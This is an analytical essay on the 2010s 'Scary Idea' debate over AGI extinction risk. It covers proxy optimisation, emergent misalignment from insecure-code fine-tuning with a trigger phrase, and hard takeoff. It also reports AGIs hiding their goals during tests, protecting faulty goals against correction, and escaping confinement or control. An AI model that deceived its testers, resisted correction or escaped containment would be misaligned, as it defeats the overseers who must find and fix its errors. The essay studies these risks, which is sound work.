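Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this is a disaster. For any utility level *u*, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or below if the feasible states at least as good as *u* form a compact set and a missing attribute can fall far enough. Compactness here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity without the world becoming either impossible or worse than *u*. The theorem also shows that if the compactness condition fails, the guarantee fails too.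 Diminishing returns are one natural way to satisfy the condition, because each additional unit of a mentioned good is then worth less compared with the unmentioned good that the robot gives up for it.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the system raises them evenly, utility climbs to 20, when all four values are at 5, and then falls as the system continues. If diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, and a utility of about 14.1.

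That is only slightly worse than the start. To see what separates a modest loss from a total one, imagine an AGI with 100 units to spend on five goods: health, knowledge, friendship, beauty and novelty. It divides the budget in proportion to the weight it gives each good, and the correct split is 20 units each. The table shows how much value is left if it gives novelty the wrong weight. In one column the goods add, so overall value is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, and in the other they multiply, so it is the fifth root of their product.

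| What the AGI does | Units for novelty | Value left if goods add up | Value left if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights all five correctly | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Gives novelty a tenth of its proper weight | 2.4 | 95% | 77% |
| Omits novelty, but must leave it 5 units | 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Omits novelty altogether | 0 | 89% | 0% |

Yudkowsky's claim corresponds to the bottom right-hand corner. It requires that goods multiply, so that no amount of health or beauty makes up for having no novelty. It also requires that the AGI leave a good out entirely and that nothing else protect it. If the AGI instead gives novelty a tenth of its proper weight, more than three quarters of the value survives. Builders who "miss slightly" might make either mistake, so they might lose all of the value or less than a quarter of it.

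### What the result depends on

The theorem requires a shared resource, because a robot that could make more of everything would never have to sacrifice anything. It also requires that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall very low, and that the robot keeps optimizing after the early gains. The recommender in the example would have been a success if someone had stopped it when utility reached 20. Finally, the theorem assumes that the human gives the robot one proxy and never changes it.

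Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relaxed some of these assumptions. If the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are, a suitable proxy can only produce gains, but it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down. The human can instead keep updating the proxy to mention whichever attributes matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement up to a point if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If the robot might destroy an enormous amount of one good for a tiny gain in another, the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

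The theorem is therefore a good formal version of Yudkowsky's worry, but most of the danger comes from assumptions that Goertzel would dispute. It assumes that builders give an all-powerful optimiser a list of goods and never correct it afterwards, which Goertzel did not plan to do. Whether people could keep correcting an AGI is a separate question.

Adding something to a goal can be as damaging as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, after which the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the reward is 100 and the whole cycle takes 1,000 steps, so the agent averages 0.1 per step. If the designers mistakenly add a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate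 state, the agent's best plan is to stay there forever and never reach the goal. The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 50 times what the agent could average per step by doing what the designers wanted.

The agent would not make this mistake if it could reach the real goal every few steps. The damage from a small error therefore depends on the world as well as on the size of the error, which is a reason to distrust general claims that a small error is or isn't lethal.

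### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility premise in a 2022 essay on counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk. She pointed out that people's values differ, and would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, so human values are a region rather than a single point. If an AGI's values fell inside that region, you would have no more reason to fear its rule than another human's.

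This is a sharper version of Goertzel's point about the many forms of value. It does not mean we are safe, because a future run by one human with unlimited power could also be terrible. Most people can live alongside neighbours with different values partly because no neighbour can rearrange the whole world. Still, few people would call it *highly likely* that a randomly chosen neighbour would kill everyone.

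Grace also argued that machines can learn complicated concepts very well, and gave faces as one example. A face with one feature slightly wrong can look horrible, yet by 2022 AI systems could generate faces that most people would take for photographs.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky years before. Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that want people to be happy. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recounts Hibbard's indignant response that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do and would certainly not be fooled by a microscopic picture of a smile.

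Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell real smiles from pictures of them, but it could know what people value without valuing it. If its training had rewarded it for smiles and never distinguished real ones from pictures, it might want the pictures anyway. Even if it recognized human smiles flawlessly, they would be an imperfect measure of what people value, because people can smile when they are drugged.

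The evidence on faces has a similar limit. A system that generates faces is meant to produce typical ones, whereas an optimiser looks for the image that scores highest on a computer's measure of "face", which may not look like a face at all. A learned concept can be accurate for nearly every case people meet and still fail at the extremes, where a powerful optimiser would search. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for an AGI that acts in fairly ordinary ways than for one that searches for the best possible arrangement of all matter.

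One reader who partly agreed with her asked whether, even if some AGIs were docile and followed human norms, they would do what was necessary to stop another AGI whose goal was to control everything. If not, they would offer little protection. That is a fair concern about the world as a whole, but it does not make a near miss lethal in itself.

### A worse future or no people?

Yudkowsky was writing about how much the future would be worth, while the Scary Idea is about whether humans will be alive. A future could be worth little even if humans survive. For example, LessWrong describes a future without novelty as one full of individuals who replay a single optimal experience forever. Those individuals could be human, in which case the future would be an existential catastrophe without human extinction.

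A near miss may even make survival more likely. An AGI with nearly all human values would care about human life, health and friendship, because those are a large part of what people value. If it valued everything people do except freedom, it might keep everyone safe and comfortable in a place they could never leave.

Some near misses would be lethal. An AGI that wanted as many happy lives as possible, but did not care whose lives they were, might replace us with smaller creatures that need less food. An AGI that wanted to end suffering and did not value life might kill everyone painlessly. Both lack the value that protects people who already exist. To argue from the fragility of human values to extinction, someone has to show either that builders are especially likely to miss that value or that they will miss so badly that hardly any human values are left, and neither follows from the boredom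 example.

Humanity could survive and still have a future far worse than the best possible one. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future if it survives is only 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best future (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Someone who accepted these numbers could agree with Yudkowsky that the loss of value is the bigger problem, and with Goertzel that humanity will probably survive.

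### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, researchers have had some evidence of how a narrow fault in training affects the rest of an AI's behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or about AI and humans.

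The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

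Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention to deceive. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. This model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present but looked normal otherwise, so someone who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the problem.

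In *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models. In another 2026 paper, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why the fault spreads. They could train a model to give bad advice in one area only, but they had to penalise changes in its other behaviour. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable. The same preference for simple solutions makes networks generalise well in other tasks.

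These experiments support the fragility premise in one respect, since a fault in a narrow task damaged behaviour far beyond it. But the models moved away from many values at once, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that keeps every human value except boredom. He wrote that he had not predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good qualities were becoming tangled together inside the models.

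If he is right, the calculation with 100 essential values is too pessimistic. It gave a 0.6% chance of success because it treated each value as a separate chance to fail. If the values come as a bundle, and builders have a 95% chance of getting the bundle right, the chance of success could be closer to 95%. But one mistake can then spoil many values together.

The experiments are weaker evidence about builders who miss *slightly*. The training data consistently showed an assistant quietly sabotaging its users, in thousands of examples that no careful builder would include on purpose. Even after this training, most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Betley and colleagues also measured what the models wrote in reply to questions, which tells us little about what a far more capable system would do with real power. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were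 enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour, once they knew something was wrong with it.

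## Would builders get the chance to find and fix a mistake?

People rarely build anything complicated correctly the first time. A new aircraft has faults, test pilots and engineers find most of them, and the version that carries passengers is much safer. If AGI builders could work like this, wrong values in their early attempts might not matter much, because they could notice the error and retrain the system.

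Suppose a new AGI has a 0.9 chance of containing a flaw that would eventually kill everyone. If its builders find and repair nine out of ten such flaws in time, the chance of extinction drops to 0.09. A defender of the Scary Idea who puts that chance above 0.8 has to argue that builders would repair fewer than one in nine.

A hard takeoff would explain why builders repaired so few flaws, since the AGI could go from manageable to unstoppable before anyone had finished studying it. Even without a hard takeoff, an AGI might hide its flaw, or its builders might see the flaw and carry on because a competitor was close behind.

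### From human level to far beyond

The argument for a hard takeoff starts from the fact that people design AI systems, so an AGI that can do whatever people can do can design them too. It improves its own program or designs a successor. The new version is better at designing AI, so it finds further improvements, and the process repeats. If each round is quicker than the last, the AGI may soon be vastly more intelligent than the people who built it.

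In the Less Wrong thread on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a reader imagined someone copying Yudkowsky's brain into a computer and running millions of copies at 1,000 times his normal speed. The copies would try out changes to their own code, give the changed versions intelligence tests, discard the ones that did worse and duplicate the ones that did better. The reader thought this could produce a singularity in a week. Each copy would do about 19 years of thinking in that time.

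Another reader called the scenario laughably overoptimistic, partly because it assumed that a copied brain would need little computing power. The reader who had proposed it replied that if software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving in the meantime and will be more than fast enough when the software works. This is a good reason to take sudden progress seriously, and it applies to other kinds of AGI too. But if the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, they will have little left to run copies.

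The process also might not speed up, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose an AGI takes a year to double its ability, by some measure. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take slightly less than two years, and the last five, which make the AGI 32 times as capable, take about three weeks. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the last, ten doublings take 113 years.

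One reader expected software to follow something like the slower pattern, with big early gains from the easiest changes and smaller gains afterwards. The reader thought growth would accelerate only if the AGI kept adding hardware, which would require control of electronics factories and assembly robots, and that people would have a good chance of noticing this. Someone replied that an AGI might seize what it needed, and mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that had sabotaged industrial equipment. But sabotaging a machine is much easier than running a chip factory for years without its owners objecting.

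A sceptic in the thread asked why self-improvement should not be very limited. Gandhi doesn't want to hurt people, but he might end up wanting to if he took a pill that changed his mind substantially. An AGI that cannot tell how a change will affect its goals has a similar reason to be careful, so it might improve itself slowly to protect its current goals. This would give people more time to find and fix a mistake, at least until the AGI learned to check its changes.

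Researchers now measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and developers say how much AI speeds up their own research. Such measurements can show whether progress towards human-level ability is gradual, but they are weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Progress that is steady while people do most of the research could stay steady, accelerate or level off once AIs do it.

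The share of the work that an AI does is also easily confused with how much it speeds the work up. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double the team's speed. To speed up the research further, it would also have to make the experiments faster or reduce the number needed.

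### Goertzel's threshold

In his post of 29 October, Goertzel replied that a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AGI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and that progress to that level would be gradual. Muehlhauser and Goertzel left open "a slow or hard takeoff" in the points of agreement they listed in January 2012.

If Goertzel was right, builders would see systems that reasoned like a child, then like an average adult, and would know that they were approaching the dangerous level. But he did not say how long they would have once systems reached it. Progress could be gradual up to human level and extremely fast afterwards, as many of his critics expected.

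His threshold may also be the wrong one to watch. To improve itself, an AGI needs to be good at designing AI, and it could have this ability while being worse than most people at understanding jokes or looking after a baby. Goertzel's plans made such an uneven system more likely. In his funding post, he had suggested combining an AGI toddler with narrow AI systems that performed particular tasks far better than any human. If one of those tasks were programming, the combined system might be able to rewrite itself while it still talked like a four-year-old.

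Goertzel could reply that programming is only a small part of building an AGI. His project had taken many years of thought about psychology, mathematics and computer science, and he still expected to need several pieces of research as hard as a PhD thesis. A toddler-level AGI that wrote flawless code might not know what to write. This makes a takeoff from a system with one exceptional skill less likely, but it suggests that builders should watch for skill at AI research rather than wait for a machine that seems brilliant in general.

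### The plan to experiment first

Goertzel proposed using the time before that point to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and use the results to develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.

Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead or pause, and Goertzel argued that it would do so with far better knowledge than anyone had in 2010. He also suggested an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the human race and prevent AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

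Experiments could answer some questions that both sides had been debating without evidence. Suppose researchers raised 50 artificial toddlers the same way, and ten learned to cheat at games when nobody seemed to be watching. The researchers could change how they taught the next 50 and see whether fewer cheated. They could also check whether the more intelligent toddlers were kinder, which would bear on Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence brings empathy.

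Results from experiments on simpler systems might not carry over to a much more capable one. A toddler who never steals money may have good values, or may not know what to do with money. Goertzel himself strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be unpredictable to a nontrivial degree. He meant this as an argument that safety can't be proved, but such unpredictability would also make it harder to predict an AGI's behavior from experiments on its predecessors.

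A capable AGI might also behave well during the experiments on purpose, like the schemers Carlsmith described. In replies to a list of Yudkowsky's claims on Econlib (2016), a blogger agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI that wanted only paperclips would hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain to win.

An AGI that successfully hid its goals could make experiments misleading even if its abilities grew slowly. But it would have to start hiding them as soon as it realised that people might change them, when it might not yet be very good at lying. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of catching a clumsy liar. If the AGI takes two years to become a good liar, they have about a 71% chance of catching it first. If it takes one month, they have a 5% chance. The danger from hidden goals therefore depends partly on how fast the takeoff is and how hard the researchers look.

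Another weakness in Goertzel's plan is the choice at the end of the experiments. He listed a pause as an option, but later in the same post he said that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, even very alarming results might not lead to a pause. That leaves the AGI Nanny, which would have to be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building something dangerous. A mistake in the Nanny's own goals could be very hard to correct, because it might treat an attempt to correct it as something it was supposed to prevent.

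### Is it safe to run a test?

Some of Goertzel's critics thought the experiments could be fatal, because the run that revealed a bug in a self-improving program might also start the takeoff. One reader remarked that even the small programs they wrote usually failed the first time.

A sceptic thought this sounded crazy and asked whether these people were programmers, since programmers learn to test the parts of a program separately. The reply was that such tests might well be safe and would certainly help, but nobody should trust a program just because it passed them, since parts that work separately can fail when combined. Someone would eventually have to run the complete AGI, and the critics wanted a formal check of its design first.

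The sceptic answered that the real question was whether testing was more dangerous than not testing. This would be a strong reply to someone who wanted to release an untested AGI, but the critics wanted to keep it switched off until they had checked it. Another reader raised a better objection to relying on a formal check, which was that a proof about something as complex as an AGI would be as likely to contain bugs as the program. This reader still wanted researchers to move towards formal checks, because the usual practice in AI was to publish everything and take no safety precautions.

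Someone asked whether the AGI could fix its own bugs. One reader replied that its bug-fixing ability could also have bugs, and asked how builders would fix those before the AGI used that ability on the part meant to stop it from killing everyone. The reader added that the AGI might not agree with its builders about what counted as a bug, and gave an example from a science fiction story. A spaceship's creator tells it that their goal is to reach the stars, but sets a course to land on a planet. The ship decides that the course is a human error and corrects it.

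Whether an AGI would have reason to fix a bug in itself depends on the kind of bug. An AGI that wants to cure cancer but makes mistakes in arithmetic has a good reason to correct its arithmetic. An AGI with a faulty goal would have a reason to protect that goal, as Omohundro had argued. People could still correct the goal if they noticed the error while the AGI lacked the power to stop them.

One reader proposed experimenting with an AGI that could not rewrite itself freely. The AGI would design an improved version of itself and give the code to researchers, who would decide whether to run it. The reader was reasonably confident that a runaway takeoff was impossible until an AGI's IQ went well past the human maximum, and suggested that a few dozen AGIs with IQs between 180 and 220 might design a safe AGI in a year, with a proof for people to check. Human researchers might need decades.

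Others asked how the reader would limit the AGIs' IQs, and whether an AGI might find a security hole and start modifying itself anyway. Stopping to examine every version might also make self-improvement difficult to study, if nothing interesting happened until many rounds had passed. The proposal still seems better than either extreme, but researchers would have to understand the code they approved. Suppose each new version contained a million lines and a careful reader could check 1,000 lines a day. A team of 100 would need ten working days per version, and they might still miss something the AGI had deliberately hidden.

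The sceptic who had defended testing could not believe that people clever enough to build an intelligent machine could not build a test environment that restrained it. Defenders of the Scary Idea often replied with the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing an imprisoned AI tries to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The sceptic pointed out that nobody has to give one person the power to release the machine and let them chat with it. That is right about the experiment, but an AI could also escape through a fault in the software that confines it.

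In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their tests. Critics of Goertzel's plan can cite these incidents as evidence that running a test is risky, his supporters as evidence that people can discover such failures and survive them, and both can be right. The incidents make it harder to assume that a test environment will contain an agent, but these agents did not go through a hard takeoff, so people could still improve their precautions.

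### Careful and careless projects

Waiting for a proof is also dangerous, because somebody else may finish an AGI in the meantime. One reader said that it would then be irrelevant whether your own machine is friendly. Another described the relation between rigour and risk as U-shaped, because a project with too little rigour produces a disaster and one with too much loses to a less rigorous project.

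An example shows why the risk falls and then rises. Suppose a careful project's AGI would have an 80% chance of killing everyone if it were run today, and each further year of checking halves that chance. Careless rivals have a fixed chance each year of finishing first, and their AGI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone. The table gives the total chance of extinction.

| Years of checking | Rivals have a 10% chance each year | Rivals have a 1% chance each year |
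|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 32% | 12% |
| 6 | 43% | 6% |
| 10 | 59% | 9% |

If rivals are close behind, the project should stop checking after about three years and accept a 10% chance that its own AGI is lethal. If they are far behind, it should check for about six years. It shouldn't wait for certainty in either case. But the example assumes that a safe AGI, once built, somehow keeps careless projects from causing a disaster later. If it doesn't, finishing first achieves much less, and the project would do better to find a way to slow its rivals.

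The race also creates problems for Goertzel's alternative. He wanted to proceed openly, and OpenCog's code was available to anyone. One reader worried about what would happen if an AGI's creators published its source code, or if someone stole it. A lone AGI could take its time over each improvement and check that each successor shared its values. But if several AGIs were improving themselves at once, the least cautious would get ahead.

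Goertzel's experiments could teach careful people about AGI ethics, but they could also give careless people a working AGI to start from. He recognised part of this danger. Keeping the work secret would reduce it, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check the work and for humanity to decide together what to do with the results.

Competition can make mistakes lethal without a hard takeoff. Suppose a company discovers that its AGI sometimes deceives people and estimates that a fix would take a year. If the company expects a competitor to finish its own AGI in three months, it may release the AGI and hope to fix it later. In that case, the builders have found the mistake and know how to fix it, but don't take the time to do so.

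### Hanson's doubt about a local takeover

Robin Hanson rejected the Scary Idea for a separate reason. He thought it implausible that one local system would suddenly pull ahead of everyone else and take over. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to transform the world very quickly, with progress spread across many companies and countries.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008. In a November post, which they later included in a book of the debate, Hanson discussed tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these tools form a cycle. For example, better computers help engineers design better chip-making machines, which help them make better computers. If a cycle is short and its links are strong, all its tools can improve especially fast. Hanson observed that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly.

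Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much. If *k* is 0.5, the whole series is worth twice the original improvement (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If *k* is 0.9, it is worth ten times as much. The total can grow without limit only if *k* stays at 1 or above. In this model, a burst of improvement runs out because *k* falls below 1, perhaps because people have already found the easy improvements.

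An AGI that designs better AGIs would form an extremely short cycle with strong links, which is where rapid improvement is most likely by Hanson's account. He observes that these bursts usually end quickly, which is evidence against a hard takeoff. But most earlier cycles included people, who did not become more intelligent as their tools improved. It is unclear how much we can learn from the history of ordinary tools about a cycle in which the designer improves too.

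Even if the improvement continues, one project may not get far ahead. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's total research ability and doubles its own every month. If nobody else improves, it matches the rest of the world in about ten months. But if a rival that started with the same ability can copy each advance within a month, the rival is never more than one doubling behind. So whether a takeoff is local depends on how easily others can buy, copy or steal the improvements, and on whether they can afford the computers to use them.

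*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) describes a later debate between the two men at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued, against Hanson, that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought people could probably infer little about him from his win, because contrarians usually win such debates.

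The Econlib blogger who had agreed that a paperclip-making AI would hide its goals also sided with Hanson about rapid gains in capability. These positions are consistent, because an AI can have good reason to deceive people and still be unable to take over if it has no large advantage over everyone else, including other AIs.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that people would see concrete signs of problems before it was too late. He therefore thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later and could spend their resources on something else until then. This is reasonable if useful safety work can be done quickly after the signs appear. If the work takes 20 years and the signs appear five years before the danger, people should start long before they see any signs.

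If Hanson is right, a single AGI with the wrong goals is less likely to leave everyone else helpless. His argument is less reassuring about mistakes that many AGIs share. If ten companies train their systems in the same way, all ten systems may end up with the same flaw and might not restrain each other. The other nine companies could still learn of the flaw when the first system misbehaved. That would help if the system misbehaved before it could cause a catastrophe, and if the companies were willing to stop using systems they already depended on.

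## Who had to prove what?

Nobody in 2010 knew how likely an AGI was to kill everyone, so much of the argument was about who had to supply the evidence. Goertzel and his critics used different rules to decide this, and each side thought the other had to supply it.

### Two burdens of proof

Goertzel relied on the rule that anyone who asserts something has to support it. His distinction between the possible and the likely rests on this rule. He drew this distinction in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, in reply to an imagined reader who admitted that nobody had rigorously shown the Scary Idea to be true but asked what would follow if it were.

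His critics relied on the rule that anyone who exposes other people to a danger has to show that it is acceptable. This report calls that rule the burden of safety. Under it, a company that wants to sell a new pill has to show that the pill is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that it is poisonous.

The two rules are compatible. If a neighbour says the boiler you have installed in your block of flats will probably explode, they should give a reason for saying "probably". But you shouldn't light it if you have no idea whether it will explode, even if the neighbour has no such reason.

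Goertzel was right that his critics had not shown disaster to be likely. But he also wrote that he had no strong sense of how probable a good outcome was, so he had not met the burden of proving safety either.

In the Less Wrong thread on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, one reader called Goertzel's distinction "just wrong", because possible and likely outcomes differ only in probability. The reader argued that Goertzel should accept the Scary Idea unless he was certain the chances were very low. This confuses the two burdens. Being unable to rule out a bomb in an abandoned suitcase is a reason to leave it alone, but not a reason to conclude that the suitcase is highly likely to contain one.

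The same reader then restated the Scary Idea as the view that, with stakes so high, "unlikely" is not good enough. Another participant noticed that most people in the thread were falling back on something like this, and thought it more defensible. I agree, but this view is a rule about how to act, whereas Goertzel had rejected a prediction.

Safety is harder to show when testing is dangerous, and the demand for a formal proof depends on the belief that testing an AGI could be fatal. One reader pointed out that nobody needs a formal proof that a drug is harmless, because researchers can test it on rats. But if giving the drug to one rat, or simulating it on a computer, could poison every living thing, and most possible drugs were poisons, extreme caution would make sense.

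The burden of proof also depends on what people are being asked to do. One reader who donated to the institute thought it was right to fund research on the risk, but that the evidence was too weak to justify obstructing AI research, giving people nightmares, asking them for most of their money or leaving Holocaust comparisons on researchers' blogs. Another participant tentatively supported working on a theory of human preferences so that it would be ready in time, but saw little use in campaigning against anyone doing AI research.

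### Small chances of enormous losses

Several critics said that we should compare expected values rather than bet on the most likely outcome. The critic who had valued extinction at −1,000,000 and success at 1 considered even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. Another reader thought that the 1% estimate was 100 to 1,000 times too high. Even at the bottom of that range, one in 100,000, going ahead is worth about 1 − 10 = −9, which is still worse than stopping. The critic replied that −1,000,000 probably understated the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that everyone's estimates should have wide error bars. The result depends heavily on the million-to-one ratio, which the critic had simply chosen.

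One participant had started spending time with atheists and hoped never to see Pascal's wager again. Blaise Pascal argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth betting on God even if you doubt that he exists. Alignment Forum's *Pascal's Mugging* describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an absurdly large number of people if you refuse. If the number is large enough, the expected number of deaths is enormous even if the stranger is almost certainly lying, but most people would still keep the five dollars.

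A reader defended the 1% calculation against this comparison. The reader argued that the mugging wrongly includes one extremely improbable outcome and ignores all the others that are about as improbable, such as some other being killing just as many people if you *did* pay. A 1% chance is different, the reader said, because things with a 1% chance happen quite often. The reader added that the remaining 99% should not all count as "everything goes fine", since it may contain several other outcomes that each have about a 1% chance.

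This is a good defence of taking a 1% risk seriously, but it leaves open whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion. As an example of a danger nobody could disprove, Goertzel suggested that an alien race might be waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333. He asked whether this was really more outlandish than the Scary Idea. His example shows that we can't demand absolute certainty of safety, because nothing could meet that standard. But his critics had at least some reasons to connect AGI with extinction, such as the usefulness of power for almost any goal, and there are no comparable reasons to connect an IQ of 333 with an alien attack.

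Ignoring every small probability would also be a mistake. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a road. Looking is very unlikely to save you on any one occasion, but if not looking adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit each time, someone who crosses once a day without looking for 50 years has about a 17% chance of being hit at least once. The risks from AGI projects could add up in the same way. If each of 1,000 projects had an independent 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63%, even though each project could dismiss its own risk as negligible.

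### The dismal theorem

Another reader worried that people might treat uncertainty itself as an argument for caution, and mentioned the "dismal theorem" of the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, who was writing about climate change. According to the reader's summary, Weitzman averaged over a whole family of probability distributions for the damage, because we don't know which model is right. Extreme disasters kept enough probability to make the expected cost infinite. That makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible, and Weitzman concluded that we should spend more than we do now.

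A simplified example shows how this can happen. Imagine a disaster with a 1/2 chance of killing two people, a 1/4 chance of killing four, a 1/8 chance of killing eight, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one expected death, so the total is infinite. If the chances instead fall faster, to 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the expected number of deaths is only 3. But someone who gives this milder model a 99% chance and the first a 1% chance still gets an infinite expected number of deaths.

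The expected number of deaths is finite if the damage has a limit. If the disaster can kill at most 8.6 billion people, roughly the number alive today, the worse model gives 34 expected deaths, and the weighted average of the two models is about 3.3. Raising the limit to a billion billion people raises the average only to about 3.6. In this example, a small doubt about the model justifies drastic action only if the losses have no limit.

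Jim Manzi criticised Weitzman's argument as an elaborate version of the precautionary principle. If the mere chance that our models are wrong justified more spending, then someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the most mysterious risk. The reader who summarised the exchange thought the same reasoning could justify a campaign against murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners, but supported asteroid defences because an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits strongly favoured them.

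One reader replied that the talk about uncertainty was a distraction, and that what mattered was how much weight we give to future generations and whether money spent on one risk would do more good if spent on another. Another reader asked whether anyone at the institute had argued from uncertainty, since its people seemed to be giving positive reasons why Friendliness was hard. The first reader agreed that the institute was making the stronger claim that an unfriendly AGI was very likely.

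Manzi's objection therefore does little to weaken the Scary Idea itself. It is a stronger objection to the fallback claim that disaster *could* happen, because people who made that claim still had to explain why this possibility deserved more attention than others.

### Privileging a hypothesis

Each side accused the other of "privileging a hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility without enough evidence to favour it over the rest. One reader criticised a participant on these grounds for thinking that a superintelligent AGI would want to cooperate with us. The reader compared this to a detective who opens a phone book at random, suspects the first person he sees and announces that this person has no alibi, when many other people in the book have none either.

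Another reader also accused the Scary Idea of privileging a hypothesis. The reply was that expecting a superintelligence to pursue our specific values would be privileging a hypothesis, whereas the Scary Idea says only that it most likely won't pursue them.

The reply works only if we know nothing about how the AGI came to exist. If its builders were trying to give it our values, we have a reason to single out those values, just as a detective has a reason to single out someone whose fingerprints are on the weapon. The builders' intent may be weak evidence, because they can fail, but it makes our values more than a random guess. "Something else" also covers many outcomes in which people survive. To single out extinction, the critics needed a further argument, such as Omohundro's argument that an AGI with almost any goal would seek more resources.

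The reader who had criticized the Scary Idea also pointed out that nobody had a good estimate of how much extra care would improve a developer's AGI, or how much it would reduce the developer's chance of finishing before less careful projects. The reader thought that people who recommended caution were assuming without evidence that the improvement would outweigh the reduced chance of finishing first. This is a fair criticism of the recommendation, because someone who wants others to stop work has to argue both that the danger exists and that stopping would reduce it.

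### Pascal's scams

The computer scientist Nick Szabo revived the argument in 2012 by warning about "Pascal's scams". *Beware Pascal's Scams*, a Less Wrong discussion of his post, quotes his definition of them as movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. He confirmed that he had singularitarians in mind, who expect AI to transform the world suddenly. In an earlier comment, he had written that inventing a "quasi-plausible" catastrophe does not oblige sceptics to disprove it or pay for work against it.

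Szabo observed that simple expected-value reasoning would justify nearly $1 million of effort for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. *Probability* (2013) reprints the beginning of his post, including his first objection, that when the evidence is poor, we usually cannot tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance. At the lower probability, the same prize would justify only $1 of effort.

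He also argued that a little more evidence can dramatically change a probability based on poor evidence, and is as likely to divide it by some factor as to multiply it by that factor. This supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. If a probability of 1 in 1,000 is equally likely to become 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average of the two is about 1 in 200, so someone who expects this should already believe in a probability five times as high. For 1 in 1,000 to be the right estimate, the fall has to be ten times as likely as the rise.

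Szabo also argued, more convincingly, that a fall in the estimate is more likely because of human imagination and bias. People can easily invent frightening stories, and we hear the most memorable ones, so we should expect many of them to look less plausible on closer inspection. This is a reason to lower our estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate should end up near zero.

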